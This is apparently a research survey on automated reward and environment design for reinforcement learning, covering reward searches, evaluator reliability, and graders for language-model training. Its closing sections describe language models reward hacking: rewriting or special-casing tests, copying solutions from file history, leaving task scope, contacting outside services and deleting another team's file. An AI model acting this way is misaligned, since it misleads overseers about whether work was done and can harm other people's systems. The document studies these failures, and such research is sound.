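The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-III tried 100 designs on each of five grid problems and trained three policies per design. It scored each design on cost and on how often the policies stayed within the limits. The search returned every design that no other design beat on both measures.

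These designs matched or beat a manual design from earlier research on all five problems. In a problem about cutting off customers' supply at the lowest cost, the manual design was competitive on cost but poor at staying within limits. The search found designs that stayed within the limits in 7% more cases than a conventional solver did.

The comparison favoured the search in some ways. The search chose from 100 designs, while the manual design varied only in its penalty weight. Training was also limited to 40,000 steps and a deliberately small set of real data, which was the only data the manual design used. To address these concerns, Wolgast and Nieße took the two problems where the search had clearly outperformed the manual design and trained for 500,000 steps, with more data and ten runs per design. They then tested on data the search had never used. With DDPG, the algorithm used in the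 search, the searched designs still outperformed the manual ones on both goals.

With SAC, the searched design met the limits almost perfectly on one problem but had the worst costs of the four combinations of design and algorithm. On the other problem, it did best on average, but several runs went badly. Wolgast and Nieße conclude that the search had partly fitted the environment to DDPG, much as designers overfit rewards.

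Automatic scaling was among the few choices linked to better results across the five problems, but the manual design already used it. Wolgast and Nieße left episode length out of the search and fixed it at one step because longer episodes did so badly in early trials. They searched the other 14 choices.

### Ranges for a simulator's physics

A designer who trains a policy in simulation for use on a real robot also has to decide how much to vary friction, weight and other physical conditions. This variation, called domain randomisation, helps the policy cope with differences between the simulator and the robot, but ranges that are too wide can make the task impossible to learn.

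In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose both the reward and these ranges for a real four-legged robot. They thought searching for both together would take too much computation, so their system works in stages. Eureka first writes a reward, following added instructions about safe and smooth movement. The system then varies one physical condition at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the trained policy still works. GPT-4 chooses 16 sets of ranges within these bounds, and the system trains new policies on each. The table shows how fast the robot walked on a five-metre track when its target speed was 2 m/s.

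| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 |
| DrEureka | No variation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within the bounds | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 |

The reward alone improved little on the human design, and the gain came from matching the physics ranges to that reward. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without being given the tested bounds, 15 of 16 policies moved so violently that Ma and colleagues recorded their distance as zero. A robot trained with an ordinary Eureka reward, without safety instructions or varied physics, couldn't walk.

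The policy trained with the human design had a harder task, because it had to learn a range of speeds but was tested only at 2 m/s. Ma and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact ranking. They also had no good way to pick the best of the 16 sets in simulation, since each policy had trained under different conditions, so they tested all 16 on the robot. The 1.83 m/s result therefore comes from selection on the real robot, and 1.66 m/s is a better estimate of what a designer would get by picking one set.

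Working in stages saves computation but risks the problem that Park and colleagues identified. DrEureka never goes back to test whether another reward would work better with other ranges.

### Writing the whole specification from a description

All of these systems start with a working simulator, whereas *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) starts with a description of the task in ordinary language. Separate calls to a language model extract the objective, the decisions the agent can make and the constraints. Later calls turn these into states, actions and rewards, then write the training code and the environment, including its rules for ending an episode.

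They judged 20 attempts per task on whether the states, actions and rewards were correct and complete, whether the code ran, and whether the trained policy did the task. The table covers the three tasks that needed a new environment. A-LAMP could ask a person for clarification in these trials.

| Task | Formulation correct | Code ran | Policy worked | Policy worked, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
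| Sharing a wireless channel | 100% | 100% | 45% | 20% |
| Delivering packages by drone | 80% | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| Managing stock | 100% | 55% | 30% | 5% |

In the drone task, the code ran in 19 attempts but the formulation was correct in only 16, so at least three attempts produced working code for the wrong problem. The wireless task, unlike most tasks, has a known best policy, which is always to serve the user with the fastest connection. Je-Gal and colleagues used this policy as an independent check, and the trained policy came close to matching it.

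Their inspection could also miss errors. The published examples come from attempts counted as successes, yet two contain errors. The one for balancing a pole on a cart requires the cart's velocity never to be negative, which would stop it from moving left. The one for driving a car up a hill gives −1 per step and states the goal as minimising total reward, which would favour never arriving. These mistakes probably stayed out of training because both tasks have standard environments, but in a new environment they could change what the agent learns.

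*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a larger gap between code that runs and code that is useful for training. On each of three simulated robot tasks, the coding agent Claude Code wrote environments that ran without error in nine of ten attempts, but none produced a successful policy. ARPG, a system that formulates the problem before writing code, produced successful policies in nine, four and four of ten attempts on the three tasks.

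In *Agent²*, Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025) tried the easier task of improving existing environments. Their system rewrites the observations, actions and reward, then tunes the algorithm. It checks that the code runs and keeps a new version if training scores improve. They report that the rewriting stage raised scores in 83% of cases.

That 83% is weak evidence, because the system had up to five attempts on most tasks and kept the original if none did better. If rewriting had no effect and each score came from a single run, the best of five attempts would still beat the original five times in six, the same share. The larger gains are more convincing, such as a rise from 3,854 to 5,981 for a simulated ant trained with TD3. But the system changed all three parts in the same stage, so these results don't show which change helped.

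### Actions and ending rules

Most of this evidence concerns rewards and observations. The table shows which other parts each system could change.

| System | Actions | Ending rules |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, as tested by Park and colleagues | Yes | No |
| LIMEN | No | No |
| LERO | No | No |
| Power-flow search | One scaling option | Episode length, dropped after early trials |
| DrEureka | No | No |
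| A-LAMP | Yes | Yes |
| Agent² | Yes | No |

The only evidence on searching actions separately comes from Park and colleagues' single ANYmal result and the power-flow scaling option. A-LAMP writes rules for ending episodes, but Je-Gal and colleagues didn't test them separately or compare alternatives. This is a large gap, given that the simulated humanoid's score fell by 91% when Park and colleagues removed early termination.

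The rule for ending an episode also affects the parts that a search does change. In LIMEN's Go1 task, a hand-written rule ends an episode when the robot tilts more than about 73 degrees. The searched reward includes a bonus for each step survived and a penalty for falling, and the value of both depends on that rule. A search that changed the rule would have to test every policy under the same fixed conditions, or it could raise its score by ending episodes just before the policy fails.

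Training on a real robot also requires returning the equipment to its starting position after each attempt. *ENPIRE* (2026) has coding agents write these resets, along with safety limits and automatic success checks. People assess the results and the agents revise them before policy training begins, so a person still judges whether an attempt ends correctly.

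## Trials that check searched rewards against what people wanted

A search scores its policies with an evaluator separate from the rewards they train on, which is the main reason to expect less reward hacking. The circling bicycle, for example, collects a high training reward without reaching its goal. If the search scores policies by the share of attempts that reach the goal, the circling policy gets zero and the search drops the reward that produced it, without anyone having to work out what was wrong with that reward.

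The argument has three premises about the evaluator. It must be closer to what people want than the training rewards are. It must have access to information that reveals the failure. It must also stay accurate when a search picks the highest of many scores, because a policy can get that score through an error in the evaluator rather than good behaviour.

### How extra candidates can make selection worse

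Suppose 5% of candidate rewards produce policies that fool the evaluator completely, and honest policies can't match their score. The search then selects a fooling policy whenever at least one of its $n$ candidates produces one, which has probability

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The table compares this with an evaluator that catches nine in ten of the fooling policies. The ones it misses make up only 0.5% of candidates.

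| Candidates | Evaluator catches none | Catches 90% | Catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| 40 | 87% | 18% | 0% |

A search that trains 40 policies is much more likely to end with a bad one than a designer who trains a single policy, unless the evaluator catches every policy that would fool it, in which case extra candidates only help.

The calculation assumes that candidates are independent. In a search like Eureka's, later rounds revise the current winner, so a flaw in the first round's winner can pass to many later candidates. The calculation also assumes that policies that fool the evaluator score higher than policies that do the task as intended. If the score is a success rate, both kinds can reach 100%, and the search then has no basis for choosing between them.

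### Whether the evaluator is closer to what people want

A tie of this kind can arise when a simulated humanoid has to deliver a package. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark's success test checks whether the package arrives, so throwing counts as much as pushing.

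Their own system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, as the evaluator. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box. After each policy has trained, GPT-5 looks at images from three attempts and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward.

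In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to require both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso alone earned very little.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with each benchmark's own test and alignment with a grade for how well videos of the policy matched the instruction.

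| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

RDA's advantage over Eureka was mostly in alignment on the humanoid tasks, where there are more ways to reach the goal without following the instruction. In the package task, RDA's policy already succeeded every time when its alignment was only 0.30, so a search that used only the success rate would have had nothing left to improve. RDA's alignment rose to 0.68 in later rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

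However, a model, GPT-4.1, also did the final grading. It graded five videos of each policy, four times each, using only the video and the instruction. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one in the search to limit bias, but both models come from OpenAI. No person checked the grades, so the alignment results show agreement between two models. The comparison also favours RDA because its search selected for alignment and Eureka's did not. The scale of the grades is uncertain too, because Lee and colleagues say they divided grades of 1 to 5 by five, which can't give less than 0.2, but report 0.08 for the hand-written package reward.

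An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most searches ranked walking and crawling humanoids by the hand-written reference reward. To check the results, two authors rated clips from all the benchmark's task groups without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated whether the policy did the task (completion) and whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness).

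Of the 67 walking and crawling policies rated, nine scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was causing the strange behaviour, the BIRD team also scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The fault is therefore in the reward, and a search that maximises it need not favour walking.

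Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object more generally to searching with a metric. In *REvolve*, they argue that designers who could write a good metric for a task such as driving could arguably write a good reward just as easily. This objection is too strong for tasks with a clear end state, such as pressing a button, because the metric doesn't have to guide the agent as a reward does. But it applies well to driving, where people care about the whole trip.

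REvolve's hand-written driving metric shows how hard it is to write a formula that matches human judgment. In a simulated scene with heavy traffic, a car trained on REvolve's reward lasted an average of 135 steps out of a possible 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. The metric gave the car 0.68 and the human 0.75. Most people would see a much bigger difference between the two.

REvolve instead uses people as the evaluator. They watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The system turns the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and GPT-4 uses the comments to revise the rewards. If two policies' ratings differ by $d$ points, the standard formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-rated one with probability

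$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve with hand-written metrics and automatic feedback in place of people. Raters who had taken no part in the searches then compared the best policies from each method.

| Task | REvolve with people | REvolve with a metric | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,575 | 1,529 | 1,397 |
| Humanoid running | 1,586 | 1,514 | 1,407 |
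| Hand opening a door | 1,594 | 1,524 | 1,415 |

The rating formula implies that people would prefer policies from the human-guided search over those from the metric-guided search 57% to 60% of the time, and over those trained on hand-written rewards about 74% of the time. The true preferences may be stronger, because every policy starts with a rating of 1,500 and ratings need many comparisons to spread out.

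Using new raters is a good safeguard against policies that merely suited the people who selected them. But those people also supplied comments, so the results can't separate the benefit of their choices from the benefit of their advice. The advice may explain why the human-guided searches scored higher even on the hand-written metrics that the other searches were maximising. Each method had only two runs per task. In the larger BIRD comparison, REvolve used benchmark signals, so its strong performance there is not evidence that human evaluators help.

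A language model can also write the metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduced LEARN-Opt, which starts from written descriptions of the robot and its goal. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes three evaluation programs, each with its own metric, and the programs vote on the best reward. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran the same search with a metric they had written themselves, which isolates the effect of the evaluator. The table shows the average result of ten searches per task, after retraining with new random seeds.

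| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Search with model-written metrics | Search with the team's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Pole balancing: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

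The team's metric helped a lot on the quadcopter and ant, made little difference on the humanoid and cabinet, and gave worse results on pole balancing. It also made results more consistent for the ant, where the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Model-written metrics therefore seem to be a weakness on some tasks, even though these goals are easy to state. But the average searched reward did worse than the hand-written one on all five tasks with either kind of metric, so the metrics aren't the only weakness. A stronger language model might write better metrics and better rewards.

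### Whether the evaluator can detect the failure

The BIRD ratings also show how much a viewer can learn from video. The table compares the raters' completion scores with the benchmarks' scores for the same clips, both from 0 to 1. The last column is the rank correlation between them.

| Task group | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
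| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym (simple robots) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care tasks) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Agreement was weak in the last two groups. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward gave credit for upright forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking or crawling. On Assistax, the raters were probably too generous. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place.

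In one Assistax task, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that scored at least 75% on the reference reward pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Someone watching the video can't measure that force, but the simulator calculates it. Assistax also includes a separate reward for human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it, so an evaluator that used this reward could have caught the problem.

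The ratings come from two people who knew the tasks well. They agreed closely on completion (rank correlation 0.83 over 24 clips) but less on naturalness (0.54 over 17 clips). The Assistax figure covers only five tasks, so it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.76. The weak correlations are a reason to distrust video alone on such tasks, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it fails.

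Vision-language models face the same limits and may get less from a video than people do. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. The instruction was to win races while following standard racing rules and showing good sportsmanship. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of trained drivers on video, and the team measured how often a model made the same choices.

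| Judge | Information available | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Video | 79% |
| Model | Video and driving data | 74% |
| Model | Driving data | 71% |
| Model | Video | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model tested, GPT-4.1, came close to human agreement only when it had driving data, and adding video to that data gained just three points. Newer models may read video better.

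*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) searched for rewards that produce particular ways of moving, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. During the search, one video model described each policy's faults. The final evaluation used human preferences, simulator measurements and three different models. This design is stronger than using one kind of judge, because disagreement between judges can expose an error.

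The three models rated policies from LAPP, a rival method, at an average of 3.94 out of 5 for trotting and 4.17 for pacing, in which the legs on each side move together. The same policies scored 0% and 7% on the simulator measure. That measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so a score near zero could mean that the robot barely moved forward rather than that its legs moved in the wrong order. Barely moving would still violate the instruction, which asked for steady forward speed, and the models had facts computed from the simulator as well as the videos.

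The simulator measure also did not fully predict which policies people preferred. For a crab-like sideways crawl, one rival method's policies scored 65% and ROOT's scored 48%, yet people preferred ROOT's policies to those of the rival methods taken together. Across the three behaviours that people judged, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, and 51% is hardly better than a tie.

Video feedback still helped the search. When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the search's record of earlier experiments, the simulator measure averaged 11% over three behaviours. It fell to 2% when they also removed the video feedback. The video model wasn't used to calculate this measure, so agreement between models can't explain the drop.

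RDA's evaluator has a different problem, because it isn't fully separate from the reward. GPT-5 receives the reward's code and the value of each term at every step, with instructions to use those values when judging whether a subtask succeeded. The values can help, as when weak hand contact revealed the torso push, but they could mislead the evaluator if the reward computes them incorrectly. For example, a faulty term could give hand contact as 0.9 while the hands are beside the box. GPT-5 would then have a number in favour of success and would have to spot the contradiction in the images. GPT-4.1, which did the final grading, did not receive this information.

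### Whether the evaluator holds up under selection

An evaluator might be accurate on typical policies and still fail on the ones a search selects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a sign of this in its vision-language model, Claude Opus 5. On clips with low benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings were about as close to those scores as the human ratings were. On high-scoring clips, the model's average deviation was about 0.42, almost double its deviation on low-scoring clips, while the human raters' stayed near 0.23. In its later rounds, a search mostly has to choose between good policies, where this model was least accurate. The benchmark scores can also be wrong, as on HumanoidBench, so not every deviation is the model's mistake.

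RDA gives evidence in the other direction. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of rewards per round from one to eight on the package task and a task where an arm inserts a charger, average alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.84 and success rose from 20% to 100%. More selection improved the results, at least up to 40 candidates per search. The success rates are convincing because they don't depend on a model's judgement. The alignment gain is less certain, since GPT-4.1 may miss the same errors as GPT-5.

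The racing experiments tested what happens when nobody watches the selected policies. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained drivers on five of them. A model compared every pair of drivers and selected a winner. One of the researchers then watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. In another version, a language model wrote the comments instead. A third version kept the researcher but tried only one reward per round, which removed the selection step.

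The team ran ten searches with each version. They counted a final driver as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five comparison drivers. Those five were trained on the reward that experts had refined by hand for GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent.

| Version | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
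| One trained per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first and last versions used the same model to choose the winner, so the difference between ten valid drivers and three comes from the comments, and it is too large to attribute easily to chance. The model agreed with people on 74% of pairs, but Ma, Subramanian and colleagues report that performance still tended to diverge over the rounds when no person gave feedback.

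Trying more rewards caused no visible harm when a person commented on each winner. It also took no extra human effort, because the person still watched only one racing agent per round. This suggests that people can be useful without judging every candidate. However, the person was one of the researchers and knew what a good racing agent looks like, so a less experienced user might have missed more.

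The team added the limit on time off the track to the validity test because they had seen some policies gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. A test based on collisions alone would have passed those policies and could have ranked them highly. Designers may need to revise an evaluator after seeing what a search finds, just as they revise rewards.

The system also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check rewards against earlier comparisons and filter out bad ones before training. The filter needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing. A search collected ten per round and had at most 30 when it last used the filter, so the filter probably contributed little to these results.

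Cardenoso and Caarls concluded that designers should run the LEARN-Opt search several times and keep the best reward. The best of ten beat the hand-written reward on four of the five tasks, but the team picked it after the search using their own metrics, which the search was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer without such a metric would have to use the model-written ones again or watch the policies. For a designer who does neither, the average result is a better guide than the best one to what a single search will produce.

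None of these studies both varied the number of candidates and had people grade the policies that each search selected. That experiment would test the last premise directly. The existing results show that selection can improve behaviour over a few dozen candidates, but they don't show how long the improvement continues as a search with a flawed evaluator tries more candidates.

Human judgement also takes time. REvolve had ten people per generation each compare 20 pairs of clips. Over seven generations that makes 1,400 comparisons, or about 14 hours of viewing if the two clips in a pair play side by side. The racing system needed only four sets of comments per search, but a model made all the comparisons.

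### Whether searched rewards come closer to the reference reward

A search might also reduce errors by gradually recovering what the designer meant. If so, its rewards should become more like a carefully written one. The BIRD team tested this with the EPIC distance, which removes any potential-based bonus from two rewards and then compares their values over the same set of state changes. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between those values, the distance is

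$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale or a potential-based bonus, and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards. The team used state changes from a competent policy. They ran four search methods on ten Meta-World tasks and four Gym tasks, ten times per task for five rounds.

On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Those from the Gran Turismo method were at about 0.3, and random rewards were at 0.65. The language model therefore wrote rewards quite similar to the reference without being given it. However, these benchmarks are public, so the reference rewards may have been in the model's training data.

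Over further rounds, the rewards' average distance on Meta-World rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one, whereas chance would produce about two significant changes in total. On the Gym tasks, the distance also rose for Eureka and RDA, stayed about the same for the Gran Turismo method, and fell only for CARD.

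This isn't necessarily a fault in the search. In Singh and colleagues' theory, the best training reward can differ from the designer's objective, and the reference reward may contain errors of its own. A searched reward's distance from the reference also had almost no relation to the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on Gym. Similarly, in the racing study, drivers trained on rewards closer to GT Sophy's did not finish noticeably better. A designer therefore can't judge a searched reward by how closely it resembles a hand-written one, and has to check what the trained policy does.

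## Reports from the training of language models

Companies now train language models by having them attempt many tasks, such as fixing software, and rewarding them when an automatic grader accepts the result. Each task needs its own specification, and a mistake in one specification is easy to miss among thousands.

### A coding task as a specification

Suppose a program skips every reminder due on 29 February, and a language model has to fix the bug. The designer writes the instruction, supplies the program's files as they were before anyone fixed the bug, and lets the model run up to 100 commands. The grader then runs 200 automated tests. Before the model changes anything, three of these tests fail because of the bug and the other 197 pass. The model earns a reward of 1 if all 200 pass after its changes and 0 otherwise.

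| Part | ANYmal | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nine weighted terms at every step | 1 if all tests pass at the end |
| Observation | Body, joint and terrain measurements | The instruction and the results of earlier commands |
| Action | Target joint positions | A command or an edit to a file |
| Starting state | Terrain matched to the robot's progress | The files before the fix |
| End of episode | Body contact or 20 seconds | The model stops or has run 100 commands |

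*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at a finer scale, in which each action is a single token and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward is usually zero until the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1.

A sparse reward like this left Park and colleagues' robot hand with a score of zero. It can work for a language model because the model has already learned some programming from text, so a few attempts succeed. Developers often train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task $G$ times. The algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

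$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the task.

Designers therefore still shape these environments, mainly by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Rudin and colleagues similarly gave the ANYmal robots higher stairs as the robots improved.

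However, the coding task has no reward weights to tune, so more of the manual work goes into the tests. The model may also be able to edit the files that the grader uses, whereas a walking robot can't change its own reward formula. The tests are also the training reward, unlike the evaluator in an automated reward search, so the model learns directly from any mistake in them.

### Who builds the tasks and what they cost

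Specialised startups build many of these environments, as do companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these typical prices, except the price of a website copy, which comes from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Price |
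|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies and can reuse them for later models. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. Exclusive use of an environment costs a laboratory four to five times as much.

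Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck for improving models. Laboratories spend large sums on environments, but much less than they spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

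The interviewees said the difficulty lies in quality control. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. This supports Park and colleagues' view that specifications limit progress, although the labour in short supply here is supervision and checking more than tuning. Many interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make. The interviews also don't show how much a model would improve if its developer moved money from computing to environments.

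### What the tests can miss

Without the three failing tests in the reminder task, a model could earn the full reward by doing nothing, because the other 197 tests already passed. But a model can pass all 200 without fixing the program properly.

| Submission | Tests | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 3 fail | No |
| General fix for leap years | All pass | Yes |
| Special case for the dates in the tests | All pass | No |
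| Tests rewritten so that they always pass | All pass | No |
| Fix copied from a later version of the files | All pass | Yes |

A designer can prevent the fourth submission by having the grader use its own copy of the tests. To prevent the last one, the designer has to remove later versions of the files from their history. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models finding solutions in that history. In a review of agent evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, calls an agent's use of information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting "solution contamination".

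The special case is harder to prevent because it passes every test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of information, since the grader gives very different behaviours the same score. Suppose that of 64 attempts, one contains the general fix, one contains the special case and 62 fail. Under GRPO, both passing attempts get an advantage $A_i$ of about 5.6, so training reinforces them equally.

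On hard tasks, even a grader with a low error rate can reward a large share of wrong attempts. Suppose a grader accepts all correct work and 1% of wrong work. If 2% of the model's attempts are correct, the grader mistakenly accepts another 0.98%, so about a third of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If half of the attempts are correct, only about 1% of the rewarded ones are wrong. Designers deliberately choose tasks that models rarely solve, and these tasks need the most accurate graders.

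A designer could estimate this error rate by running the grader on empty submissions, known wrong solutions and correct solutions written in unusual ways. Barber and Denain's interviewees report making many rounds of such corrections but give no error rates. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and warns that its search may have missed others. Its counts therefore cover only detected cheating in particular evaluations and don't measure the share of graders that are faulty.

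A minimum pass rate is a weak check that a task is feasible, because it relies on the task's own grader. If a model can cheat on an impossible task, the pass rate is above zero and the task looks feasible. For tasks that no model solves, one founder's remedy is a blind solve, in which a person attempts the task without having seen the answer. A successful blind solve shows that the task is possible, but not that the grader rejects wrong work.

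### Environments that programs generate

The number of environments makes such checks expensive. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number used in current agent training at about a million. At the prices above, writing one task by hand for each would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, not including any blind solves.

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes the usual process of building and sequencing families of environments as largely manual. In its approach, an expert writes the first environment and a program mutates it into a family of variants. Some families trained agents effectively even though no single variant was enough. But variants that keep the expert's reward also keep any mistakes in it.

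Programs can also combine environments. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins automatically graded tasks into longer ones. A small language model gained training reward faster on the separate tasks but did better on other benchmarks after training on the combined ones. A developer who kept the environments with the fastest-rising reward would have chosen the separate tasks, so a search over environments, like the searches over robot rewards, needs a measure other than training reward.

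Language models can also write the environments. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders have a model write a copy of a website, but the copy is too buggy to use. Most of the robot environments that Claude Code wrote ran, but none was useful for training.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Code write transcripts of coding sessions, some with cheating and some without. After automatic checks removed weak transcripts, three software engineers reviewed the rest and rejected about 19% of them. The figure doesn't apply to graders, but it shows that automatic checks can leave many faults for people to find.

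To compare generated graders with hand-written ones, researchers would have to run both on the same attempts and have people judge the work independently. Barber and Denain report no such comparison, and laboratories have little reason to publish one if they treat their training data as secret. It is therefore unclear whether automation reduces graders' accuracy or only increases their number.

### How often language models cheat

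Several groups have measured cheating by finished models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. It counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs.

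Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were not targets. In one case, a specification error made the task impossible to complete legitimately, and the model kept trying until it contacted services outside UK AISI's systems and set off a security alert. An automated monitor found the cheating, but it can miss cases, so UK AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

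*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports much larger differences between models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

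| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so small differences in score may depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. The definition of cheating is also broad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of files and deleted a file that another team was using. The agent followed the instruction literally but ignored a limit most people would take for granted.

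The large differences show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model, but not why some models cheat less. The developers of those models may have fixed more graders, trained specifically against cheating, or changed something else. Barber and Denain also write that models became better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, but they give no way to separate these causes. A laboratory could separate them by training two copies of a model with different graders and everything else the same, but none of the interviewees describes such an experiment.

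*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses controlled comparisons, but on models that had already been trained. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents based on six models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid also varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, and 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

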